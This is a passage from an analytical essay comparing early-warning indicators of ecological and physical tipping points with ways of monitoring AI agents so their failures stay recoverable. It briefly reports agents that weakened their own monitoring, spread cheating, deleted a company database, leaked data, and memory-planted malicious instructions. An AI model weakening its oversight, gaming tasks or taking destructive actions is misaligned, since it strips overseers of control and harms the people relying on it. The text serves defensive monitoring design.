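| One variable, moving window of fixed length | near 50% | 29% |
| EWSNet, a trained classifier | about 41% | about 41% |

Guessing would score 50%. Even the method in the top row may do no better, since its 95% intervals run from 38% to 77% for monthly data and from 47% to 87% for yearly data. The standard approach, a fixed moving window, did worst on yearly data.

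EWSNet's developers trained it on simulated transitions. In monthly data, one version detected 92% of real transitions but raised false alarms on 80% of the series without a transition. A random alarm with the same false alarm rate would detect 80% of transitions, so the classifier's advantage is 12 percentage points. A second version, which differed only in how the developers scaled the training data, detected 12% of transitions and raised false alarms on 23% of the other series, which is worse than the 23% a random alarm would detect at that rate.

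The 44 series come from only four transitions, so they are far from independent. The study also assumed that each kind of plankton should give warning of a change in the whole lake, although theory predicts that only some will. These limits make the percentages uncertain, but someone monitoring a lake would also struggle to know which species to watch.

### Three requirements, tested on beehives

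An indicator can fail in practice for several reasons. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, separate them into three requirements:

1. *Plausible dynamics:* the system can go through a kind of transition that slower recovery should precede.
2. *Detectability:* the available measurements are long, frequent and precise enough to reveal the slowdown.
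3. *Predictive value:* a warning distinguishes systems that are about to change from those that aren't, early enough to be useful and better than simpler measurements do.

Honeybee colonies meet the first requirement, at least in three mathematical models. In these models, a colony shrinks as more foraging bees die, and it disappears at a critical death rate. Recovery slows as the death rate approaches that point, although the colony declines gradually, with no sudden drop at the end.

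The second requirement is much harder to meet. In simulations, the rise in variance and autocorrelation became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of data. One year of data showed no lasting signal, however often the simulated beekeeper took readings.

For the third requirement, Proverbio and colleagues used temperature records from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Beekeepers treated five of the hives against a parasitic mite. All five treated colonies survived, and four of the five untreated ones collapsed. The table shows how well a trend in each indicator separated the colonies that collapsed from those that survived. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

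| Indicator | Daily average temperatures | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-one autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in hives that later collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in hives that survived. A fall in mean temperature predicted collapse slightly better, but ten hives are too few to rank the indicators. If each hive counts once, guessing would produce scores that vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and every score in the table is within that range.

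The simulations are therefore stronger evidence against the indicators than the hives are. Temperature is also an indirect measure of a colony's health. In some hives it stayed stable for weeks while the number of bees fell, so better data on the bees themselves might give a different result.

### Epileptic seizures

Some researchers have described epileptic seizures as critical transitions. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, looked for slowing in 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 28 patients. The recordings included 105 seizures. They compared variance and autocorrelation in the four hours before each seizure with the rest of the recording, then repeated the comparison with 19 sets of shuffled seizure times to see what chance would produce.

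About one in seven of the 1,647 recording sites showed a larger difference than any of the shuffled sets. Most of those sites had lower indicators before a seizure, which suggests faster recovery rather than slower. After further checks, only two or three patients showed any slowing, at 1–2% of their sites.

Both indicators also followed a strong daily rhythm, probably because of sleep. Someone who looked only at the hours before a few seizures could mistake part of that rhythm for a warning. The data were plentiful, so the more likely explanation is that seizures don't meet the first requirement. Wilkat and colleagues suggest that noise or rapid change, rather than a gradual loss of stability, may trigger seizures. They also note that other methods have found predictors of seizures.

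### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. In many climate models it can collapse if enough fresh water enters the North Atlantic. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) used early-warning indicators to estimate when this could happen. Instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so the paper used sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute.

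Variance and autocorrelation both rose in that record. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% interval from 2037 to 2109. Their estimate assumes that the collapse is a fold bifurcation and that conditions are approaching it at a steady pace. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had judged a collapse this century very unlikely, with medium confidence.

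Much of the dispute is about when the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) might tip. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) treats the slowing as a cause for concern but warns against extrapolating it to a tipping time. One reason, given in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025), is that the indicators may not rise steadily as the threshold approaches.

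Short records are another problem. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found that the indicators gave as much as 250 years' warning in a detailed climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring, more than three times the length of the temperature record. van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated a collapse and found that the usual indicators gave different results depending on the period analysed.

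The critics have the better argument about the date, because the estimate depends on assumptions that 150 years of indirect data can't confirm. The rise in the indicators may still be a reason to worry, but nobody can yet check it against an outcome.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Many apparent successes come from historical records that researchers chose because they ended in a collapse. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this with a Californian criminal case. A mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description, and the court convicted a man who matched. But several people in a city of millions might match, so he could still have been innocent. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968.

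The prosecutor had confused the chance that an innocent person matches with the chance that a matching person is innocent. The equivalent mistake with early-warning indicators is to confuse the chance that a transition is preceded by a warning with the chance that a warning is followed by a transition.

Boettiger and Hastings showed that early-warning indicators can falsely appear to succeed when they are tested on records chosen because they ended in collapse. They simulated animal populations under constant conditions, so no threshold was approaching, and selected 266 that had died out by chance. In many of these, variance and autocorrelation rose more before the collapse than in identical populations that survived.

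A stable population tends to return to its normal size, so it dies out by chance only after a rapid run of losses, which appears in the data as high variance and high autocorrelation. An analyst who studied only the collapsed populations would conclude that the indicators had detected a deteriorating environment, even though the environment never changed.

Records that all end in collapse also can't show how often a method gives false alarms. A method that always gives a warning would score 100% on them, and the EWSNet version that classified only 20% of stable lake series as stable would probably score about 92%. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, add that researchers rarely publish studies that find no signal, which makes the published record look even better.

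To measure false alarms, Jäger and Füllsack simulated 12 kinds of smooth growth and decay, each with two kinds of noise. None could have a critical transition, yet variability and autocorrelation rose together in 11 of the 24 combinations. Removing the trend eliminated all 11 false warnings. It also eliminated the warning signs in real data on global surface temperature.

Experiments avoid the selection problem if they report every population, including those that survive, so the yeast and cyanobacteria results are stronger evidence than a larger number of historical collapses would be.

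### What a warning is worth

The chance that a warning is right also depends on how common transitions are. Take the EWSNet version that caught 92% of transitions and cleared 20% of stable series, and suppose that 5% of the systems it monitors are approaching a transition. By Bayes' theorem,

P(transition | warning) = (0.92 × 0.05) / (0.92 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.95)

= 0.046 / 0.806 = 5.7%

The warning raises the probability that a system is approaching a transition only from 5% to 5.7%. Out of 1,000 systems, 50 are approaching a transition and 46 of those get a warning, but so do 760 of the 950 stable ones.

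O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the classifier could still be useful where missing a transition is worse than intervening unnecessarily. That is a weak recommendation, because the classifier raises 806 alarms in 1,000 cases. Inspecting all 1,000 systems would take only 24% more work than inspecting those 806, and would also find the four transitions that the classifier missed.

The next table compares this classifier with the best result from Clements and Ozgul's experiment, a 65% detection rate for collapses with about 10% false positives. The table uses that 10% as the chance that a stable system triggers a warning.

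| Systems approaching a transition | After a warning from the lake classifier | After a warning from the laboratory score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 5.7% | 25% |
| 50% | 53% | 87% |

If the laboratory score worked as well elsewhere, three out of four warnings would be wrong at a base rate of 5%, but a warning could easily justify a check that takes little effort. At a base rate of 1%, about 15 out of 16 warnings would be wrong. The indicators are therefore most useful where there is already another reason to expect trouble.

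### Measuring resilience directly and tailoring the model

Supporters of early-warning research accept many of these limits. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend reading the indicators as evidence that resilience is changing, not as predictions of imminent collapse. They acknowledge that the indicators don't show when a change will come or how large it will be.

O'Brien and colleagues favour measuring resilience more directly, by estimating from data how strongly the species in a community affect one another and calculating the community's stability from that. They cite work by Ushio and colleagues that identified vulnerable periods in fish communities in this way. Such measures also apply to systems with no critical transition ahead. However, O'Brien and colleagues did not test this approach on their nine lakes, so their study does not show whether it would do better than the usual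 indicators, which did badly there.

The evidence is better for disturbing a system and timing its recovery. This worked for the cyanobacteria, and Dai and colleagues also found that yeast took longer to return to its stable density near the threshold. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* used the same kind of yeast population, which was stable at a dilution factor of 1,400 and died out at 1,600. A model fitted to the measurements put the threshold at about 1,505. But the measurements become noisier relative to the signal as the system nears the threshold, so each one takes longer when less time is left.

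The other way is to model the particular system. Boettiger and Hastings fitted a model of an approaching fold to their 266 chance collapses and got no false warnings, though they caution that the selection problem can still affect this method. Van Westen and colleagues propose tracking how much fresh water the Atlantic circulation carries across the ocean's southern boundary, because this reached a minimum before the collapse in their simulation. By that measure, the real circulation is on course to tip, but the indicator is based on one simulated collapse in one climate model.

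EWSNet's developers likewise advise retraining it on data that resemble the target system. O'Brien and colleagues did not retrain it, which may partly explain its poor results. They also ask whether someone with a model good enough for the retraining would learn more from that model than from EWSNet.

Direct measurement has the stronger support so far, because the evidence for it comes from controlled experiments where the outcome is known. It is also easier for AI agents than for lakes, because a company can copy an agent system and inject faults into the copy. But the result depends on the size of the fault. In the earlier example of agents sharing a database, doubling the rate at which errors spread barely slowed recovery from a ten-record fault. A 60-record fault would have made the change obvious, as the salt did with the yeast, because the database recovers from a fault that size before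 the doubling but never does afterwards.

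## Monitoring designed around recovery

A company that can't forecast an agent's failures can still try to notice each one while the damage is repairable. Its monitoring has to detect the failure early enough to leave time for the repair before the damage becomes permanent.

### Working back from the undo window

Restoration is possible only if

detection time + decision time + restoration time ≤ undo window

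Suppose a storage system keeps the old version of a file for 24 hours after an agent overwrites it. Restoring the file takes three hours, and getting approval takes up to two. The company has 24 − 3 − 2 = 19 hours to detect the mistake. A daily check is too slow, because a mistake made just after one check could go undetected for 24 hours. A check every 12 hours meets the deadline.

An average detection time below 19 hours isn't enough. If detection takes ten hours on average and the times follow an exponential distribution, the chance of missing the deadline is e^(−19/10), or 15%. To cut that to 1%, the company would have to bring the average down to about four hours.

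The undo window is often shorter than the time between backups. If a nightly backup replaces the previous copy at midnight, a mistake made at 9 a.m. can be undone for 15 hours, but one made at 11 p.m. for only one hour. If detecting a mistake, deciding what to do and restoring the backup take six hours in total, and mistakes are equally likely at any time of day, a quarter of them happen too late to undo. Keeping two nightly copies guarantees a window of at least 24 hours, which is enough time to undo all of them.

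An alarm can also automatically pause the deletion of old copies. The problem then only has to be detected before those copies are due to be deleted, and a person can wait until the next morning to decide what to do. A false alarm uses a little extra storage. Colleagues can still edit the file during the pause, however, which makes a clean undo harder.

### Accurate monitors that fire too late

A monitor can be very accurate and still detect a failure too late for recovery. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied a failure in which a language model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. As monitors, they used simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and compared them using AUROC, a standard score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

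In one model, the monitor's AUROC was above 0.96 whichever layer it read. But it flagged seven times as much of the text just before the failure at the best layer as at the worst. A rule that raised an alarm only at the length limit had an almost perfect AUROC, although by then it was too late to prevent the failure.

De Negri and colleagues instead fix the false-alarm rate in advance and check whether alarms come before the failure starts. For recovery, the check should be whether alarms come before the detection deadline. That deadline could be 19 hours after an agent overwrites a file, but it has to be before an agent sends a confidential email. The false-alarm rate also matters, because at 5%, an agent that does 2,000 tasks a month would trigger about 100 false alarms a month.

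*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines whether monitors that predict agent failures detect that a run is going wrong or only that the task is hard. A monitor that only detects hard tasks could help a company decide which tasks to give an agent, but not when to interrupt it.

### How the repair burden grows

An agent that makes 100 writes a minute makes 12,000 in two hours. If no one catches a fault until then, the company may have to check all 12,000, even if only 120 are wrong. Checking one write a minute would take 200 hours. A two-hour delay is realistic. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it.

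Late detection therefore also makes restoration slower. Suppose an agent makes w writes an hour and the company can check v writes an hour. After d hours undetected, checking takes w × d / v hours. If the decision takes a hours and the undo window is W hours, then

d + a + w × d / v ≤ W

d ≤ (W − a) / (1 + w/v)

For an agent making 6,000 writes an hour, a one-hour decision and a 24-hour window, the deadlines are:

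| Who checks, around the clock | Writes checked per hour | Detection deadline |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 60 | 14 minutes |
| Ten people | 600 | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| Software | 6,000 | 11 hours 30 minutes |

The deadline depends only on the ratio w/v, so slowing the agent to ten writes a minute extends it as much as having ten people check instead of one. The calculation leaves out the time needed to find and fix anything that other people or programs did with the wrong records.

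### What to record

Good records can reduce the number of writes that need checking. For every write, the company needs the prior state, the order and cause of the change, and who has acted on it since. For a wrong customer address, the log might contain:

| Record | Example | Use in recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Prior state | "12 Mill Lane" | Putting the old address back |
| Order and cause | Write 4,817, made after the agent read note 36 in its memory | Finding other writes with the same cause |
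| Later use | The shipping program printed a label at 11:20 | Stopping or redirecting the parcel |

If note 36 is false and led to 120 writes, staff can check those 120 in two hours instead of checking 12,000 in 200.

The cause of a mistake may lie in an earlier session. Ding and colleagues warn that a malicious instruction can enter an agent's memory during an ordinary interaction and take effect much later. They also point out that deleted information can survive in summaries made from it. So deleting note 36 may not be enough, because a summary of it could lead the agent to repeat the mistake.

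Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be impractically expensive, and that the data is often spread across organizations that don't share it. They point to network security, where companies may log only one packet in 1,000. Sampling can reveal that something is wrong, but it is a poor basis for repair, because a sample of one in 1,000 would keep the prior state for only 12 of the 12,000 writes.

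A better compromise is to log every write and only a sample of the reasoning. If each entry takes 2 kilobytes, 12,000 entries take 24 megabytes, though saving earlier versions of large files takes much more space. Companies may have to build such logs themselves. *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, a report from Partnership on AI, found that current agent frameworks don't consistently generate the records companies need for monitoring.

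### How much monitoring to buy

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent as it works, flags anomalies, and either stops the agent or alerts a person. In its report on the subject, the nonprofit acknowledges that this monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, so it recommends the strongest monitoring for agents with high stakes, hard-to-reverse actions, and wide abilities. It lists handling sensitive financial data among its high-stakes examples and scheduling as a low-stakes one.

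Partnership on AI's examples of irreversible actions are financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages. All three need monitoring, but the timing differs. If a deleted file has a backup, someone can still restore it after an alarm an hour later. An alarm an hour after a leaked email can at most prevent another leak, so the useful check comes before the agent sends anything. Partnership on AI allows for this by recommending checks before actions, during them and across several steps.

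The expected-loss formula can show how much money faster detection saves. If an agent fails four times a month and each failure costs $100 an hour until it is detected, detecting failures after one hour instead of five saves 4 failures × 4 hours × $100 = $1,600 a month. If a $3,000-a-month monitor detects failures no sooner than a $500-a-month one, the cheaper monitor is the better buy.

Companies can also save computing power by reserving thorough checks for suspicious cases. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the light check flagged. But the thorough check never examines what the light one misses, so if the light check flags 90% of failures and the thorough one confirms 95% of those, the pair catches 85.5%.

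### Do early-warning indicators suit AI systems?

Early-warning indicators have had a mixed record outside the laboratory. The requirements that Proverbio and colleagues applied to beehives (plausible dynamics, detectability and predictive value) are also a useful test for AI systems.

*Plausible dynamics* rules out many agent failures. A model update changes the system all at once, and a single destructive command, like the one that deleted PocketOS's database, is a sudden shock, so neither should produce any slowing down beforehand. Slowing down is more plausible in a queue of agent requests awaiting human review as the queue nears capacity, or in a group of interacting agents whose workload rises slowly.

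If a reviewer can handle 60 requests an hour on average, the queue takes roughly 1/(√60 − √r)² hours to recover from a disturbance, where r is the number of requests arriving per hour. This estimate comes from the standard queueing model, which assumes random arrivals and review times.

| Requests per hour | Share of capacity | Average number waiting or under review | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
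| 30 | 50% | 1 | 12 minutes |
| 48 | 80% | 4 | 1.5 hours |
| 57 | 95% | 19 | 26 hours |

Recovery becomes much slower, although this simple queue has no second stable state. It could have one if agents resubmitted requests that had waited too long, because the resubmissions would keep the queue full.

*Detectability* is less of a problem than it was for beehives, because many computer systems recover quickly and log everything. In the simplest noisy model, an estimate of the return rate λ from a record of length L has a standard error of about √(2λ/L). To detect a halving of the return rate at two standard errors, an analyst needs one record from before the change and one from after it, each about 48 times as long as the initial recovery time. For the shared database of customer records, which initially takes half an hour to recover, each monitoring record would have to cover one day. For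 a system that takes a month to recover, each would have to cover four years.

The review queue falls short on *predictive value*. A manager can see that the reviewer is at 95% of capacity by counting requests, so calculating autocorrelation adds little. Indicators such as autocorrelation are more promising for interacting agents, where nobody may know how much load the group can handle.

### Studies of agents and machines

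No published study seems to show these indicators forecasting the failure of an AI agent system in real use. The closest is a simulation in *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o worked in shared factories, exchanged messages, and could help or attack one another. Agents that ran out of resources disappeared. The researchers used prompts to make about half of the agents disregard a particular value, then measured the autocorrelation of the population from one simulated day to the next. They also estimated how far the stable population was from the threshold below which it would collapse.

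| Value removed | Autocorrelation | Distance to the ridge, in agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 0.958 | 21.4 |
| None | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Power | 0.989 | 11.2 |
| Benevolence | 0.993 | 5.4 |

Autocorrelation was higher the closer the community was to the ridge, as the theory predicts. But some differences are tiny, such as the gap between 0.985 and 0.989, which is only slightly larger than its standard error with 5,320 pairs of readings per condition. The simulations also started with anywhere from 3 to 33 agents, so growth towards the stable population may have raised the autocorrelation. Most importantly, Zhang and colleagues compared fixed conditions after the fact and did not test whether a rise in autocorrelation could warn of a collapse in time, or how often it would give a false alarm.

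However, *Entropy Collapse* (2025) argues that intelligent systems can lose diversity suddenly without recovery slowing first, because the change in its models is discontinuous. That conclusion depends on the class of models it uses, since recovery does slow before a fold bifurcation, which also ends in an abrupt jump.

In *World Model Science*, Song and Cai (2026) studied how agents lose track of long tasks. When the researchers added stress to a controlled puzzle, the stress predicted collapse with an AUROC of 0.979. Stress that arose naturally in a customer-service test predicted it only modestly. Agents continued to take valid actions after their overall understanding of the task had become wrong, so a monitor that checks each action separately could miss the problem.

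The best engineering evidence comes from drones. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) analysed 247 flights with intact or damaged propellers. The drone consistently lost control at about 30% damage, and occasionally at 15% in demanding conditions. When damaged flights were compared with undamaged ones, the damaged flight had higher autocorrelation in rotor speed in 59% of comparisons at 10% damage and 76% at 15%. This is a clear trend across many flights but weak evidence about any single flight. The method also needs readings from a healthy drone for comparison, and it can't show how close a drone is to losing control.

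A company with many agents might not need a long record of each one. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (Bandara, Yu and Masuda, 2026) compared many connected parts of a simulated system at one moment. Raw variance between the parts was an unreliable warning sign because some parts normally have higher values than others. Subtracting each part's normal value first made the variance rise much more consistently before a tipping point, even when the researchers could observe only 20% of the parts. For agents, that would mean comparing each agent's error rate with its usual rate. The method's success rates come from simulations that all reached a tipping point, so they don't show how often it would raise false alarms for a stable group of agents.

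### Active probing and restore drills

Passive statistics take little extra work because they use readings a company already has. But they need a stable baseline, and a change in workload or measurement can look like slower recovery. Active probing measures recovery directly by causing a small, safe disturbance and timing the response. It continues while the agent is in use, unlike fault injection before release.

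A company could test its checks by planting 60 wrong addresses in dummy customer accounts and counting how many are corrected before the detection deadline. If all 60 are corrected, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that the true correction rate is above about 95%, but only for errors like the planted ones. A checker that finds misspelled streets may miss a correctly spelled address that belongs to someone else.

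A probe can also cause the failure it is meant to prevent. With 48 new errors an hour, the shared database normally has 40 wrong records and stops recovering if the number passes 60, so planting 25 more would make it fail. Planting ten would be safe, and it would be informative because recovery would take at least five times as long as with no new errors. Operators should test larger disturbances in a copy of the system.

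Sometimes probing individual agents is enough to predict what a group will do. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post after seeing how many of their contacts had shared it. The researchers asked a single agent about each situation 200 times and used the answers to predict how far posts would spread. The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including the share of initial posters needed for a post to spread widely.

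The predictions failed when they ignored how many contacts an agent had. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time, but one that saw 20 of 100 shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Probes therefore have to reproduce the agent's real surroundings. The experiment used a small model and one kind of decision, so it doesn't show that the same method would predict how a database error spreads.

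In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), exchanging messages appeared to help groups of language-model agents recover from disruptions, though groups of humans coped better. Messages can also spread cheating, as in Vaid's experiments, so a company should repeat its probes whenever it changes how its agents communicate.

A restore drill tests the last part of the undo-window condition. Staff restore a backup to a spare server, time the restore, and check that the data is complete and usable. The drill takes staff time and computing capacity, and the spare copy needs the same protection as the original data. With monthly drills, a backup that breaks at a random moment goes unnoticed for about 15 days on average, so automated daily restores are worth considering for important data.

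A scheduled drill doesn't test detection or most of the decision-making, because everyone already knows what to do. If a planned restore takes three hours but an unannounced one on a Saturday takes nine, the company should use nine hours to calculate its detection deadline. Even unannounced drills normally take place with the monitoring software intact. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, so a company can't assume that its monitoring will be unaffected by the failure it needs to detect.

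## Losses from which there is no recovery

The main objection to replacing failure probability with recoverability is that some losses are permanent. Good monitoring and tested backups shorten a failure, but they can't bring back a patient who has died or make a leaked secret private again. When nearly all of the harm is residual loss, recovery time hardly matters, and a company has to prevent the failure.

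### When residual loss dominates

In the expected-loss formula, f × (c × T + R), faster recovery reduces only c × T. Suppose that part is $500 per failure, from five hours at $100 an hour. Instant recovery would then save at most:

| Residual loss R per failure | Largest possible saving from faster recovery |
|---|---|
| $500 | 50% |
| $4,500 | 10% |
| $49,500 | 1% |
| $5 million | 0.01% |

In the third row, preventing one failure in a hundred saves as much as recovering instantly from every failure, and in the last row it saves about a hundred times as much.

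Recoverability also stops distinguishing between agents. If every leak exceeds the company's limit on residual loss, recoverability is zero both for an agent that leaks a secret every week and for one that leaks a secret once a century.

However, preventing a loss doesn't always require estimating its probability. A company that removes an agent's ability to email outsiders prevents it from misdirecting emails to them, without measuring how often that happens. It can also limit R in advance, for instance by giving the agent one customer's file instead of ten thousand. The company needs an estimate when the agent can't do its job without some dangerous ability.

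### Deaths, secrets, model weights and skills

Suppose an agent tidying hospital records deletes a patient's penicillin allergy at 9:00. A nurse gives the patient penicillin at 9:40, and a clerk restores the record at 10:00. The record has been fully recovered in one hour, but the patient may be dead. *Existential Risks*, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, calls a risk "terminal" if it kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly, and counts permanent severe brain injury alongside death. Compensation paid to the family does not offset any of the loss to a patient who dies.

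Disclosure can be just as permanent. When an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours, closing off access ended the exposure but could not erase any copies people had already made. The remaining loss depends on whether the exposed information can be replaced. A company can make a leaked password worthless by changing it in minutes, but it has no such remedy for an employee's leaked medical history.

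Releasing a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, is also irreversible. The Chinese company Moonshot AI offered its model Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and programming interface on 23 October 2026, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the full weights by 4 November. For those 12 days, the company could still have changed or withdrawn the model, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. If someone finds a dangerous flaw, Moonshot can publish a corrected version but can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

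Any precautions therefore had to come before the release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Removing this material had a modest effect, and most of the new hacking ability is now public.

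A release can be irreversible without being harmful. Kimi K3.1 Pro is useful for ordinary work, and Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no earlier open-weight model had scored so highly against the best closed ones. The added danger also depends on what attackers already have. DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% on the same hacking test, so an attacker who has it may gain little from Kimi. Theft of a closed model's weights would be just as irreversible, and would happen without any of the preparation that a planned release allows. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments strengthen the security of model weights.

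People can also lose the skills that recovery requires. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane helped car rental firms rebuild their bookings, which would have been much harder if nobody remembered how to manage bookings by hand. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) calls the large-scale version "slow capture", in which people come to depend on AI over years while their own competence declines and oversight weakens. Recovery time can't measure this loss well because the failure has no clear start. A company may discover it only when another failure takes far longer to repair than it once would have.

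### Why permanence defines existential catastrophe

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that could cause the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently destroy most of its potential for a good future. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) similarly defines it as a risk that could destroy humanity's long-term potential, with extinction as the most obvious way this could happen. Neither definition specifies a minimum number of deaths.

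Bostrom explains why permanence matters by citing the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. His reason was that the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and only the second war rules out any human future. By the same reasoning, a collapse of civilization is existential only if nobody ever rebuilds. Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild, and says that a plausible case for permanent collapse has to explain why they wouldn't.

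Bostrom's rule of thumb is to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule doesn't include recovery time because such a catastrophe is by definition unrecoverable. He also argues that people can't rely on observing a disaster, limiting the damage and preventing a repeat if the first disaster leaves them no opportunity to learn. Wildavsky's case for trial and error depends on having that opportunity to learn.

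The stakes can make tiny changes in probability seem enormously valuable. Bostrom takes 10¹⁶ future human lives as a conservative estimate of what the Earth could support. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save, on average,

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives

This calculation assumes that future lives count as much as present ones and that their value adds up. Some philosophers reject those assumptions. Bostrom cites James Lenman, who argues that it largely doesn't matter when humanity goes extinct, provided it isn't too soon.

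Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, either. Bostrom warns that when an analysis finds a tiny probability, most of the danger may lie in the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, in which case the true probability is 1%. The overall probability is

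0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

About 91% of the risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is flawed, so having a second team check it could be more useful than making the original estimate more precise.

### Prevention, response and resilience

It doesn't follow that prevention is the only defence against a permanent loss. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from causing extinction. The probability of extinction from a given risk is the product of three probabilities:

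P(catastrophe) × P(global, given a catastrophe) × P(extinction, given a global catastrophe)

If these probabilities are 10%, 20% and 5%, their product is 0.1%. Halving any one of them halves the product, even though this means cutting the second by ten percentage points and the third by only 2.5. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing how many times each probability can be halved with the same money. A large asteroid impact would be global almost at once, so money spent on the response layer would achieve little, and it would be better spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food production. For risks that every layer has a decent chance of stopping, they recommend spreading a large budget over all three, because each extra dollar spent on the same layer tends to achieve less.

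Two of the three layers deal with a disaster that has already begun. Extinction is irreversible, but the events that lead to it may not be. Similarly, the hospital patient's death is permanent, but restoring the allergy record within 40 minutes would have prevented it. Until a loss becomes permanent, recovery time can determine whether R occurs at all.

The formula leaves out interactions between the layers, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge. For example, travel restrictions that slow a pandemic could also slow research on a treatment.

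### Many failures at once

A failure that is easy to repair on its own can become permanent when many such failures happen at once. Companies that use the same model are exposed to the same faults, and they may also depend on the same people for repairs.

Suppose 1,000 companies use the same agent, and each loses a database to it once every 1,000 days on average. They all rely on one recovery firm, which can restore ten databases a day, and their backups expire after seven days. If the failures are independent, about one company a day needs help, and hardly anyone has to wait. Now suppose instead that once every 1,000 days, a faulty update makes all 1,000 agents fail on the same day. The firm can restore only 70 databases in the seven days before the backups expire, so the other 930 are lost permanently.

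| Companies that fail on the same day | Restored in time | Lost permanently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 140 | 70 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 930 |

If a lost database costs $10,000, the average residual loss per failure rises from almost nothing when failures are independent to $9,300 when they are simultaneous. Each company's failure probability is the same in both cases, and a drill on a single database would go equally well.

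If the firm restored databases twice as fast, it would save only 70 more companies. Automatically pausing the deletion of backups would save all the data, but the last company would wait 100 days and might go out of business before then. A better safeguard is to send the update to 50 companies a week before the rest. If the fault appears within that week, at most 50 databases need restoring, which takes five days.

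### When a failure damages the means of recovery

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn against response plans that the disaster itself can disable, such as instructions for handling a power cut that are stored only on a computer. They also describe how one event can weaken the defences against another. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway after a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights to their airport. Because of the congestion, planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and takeoff.

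An agent could cause a similar sequence if it locked the only administrator's account on Monday and deleted a project file on Tuesday. The administrator can normally restore the file from a backup that expires on Friday, and the software supplier can unlock the account within a week. Either failure alone is recoverable, but together they can make the loss permanent, because the backup may expire before the account is unlocked. Testing each recovery procedure separately would not reveal this problem.

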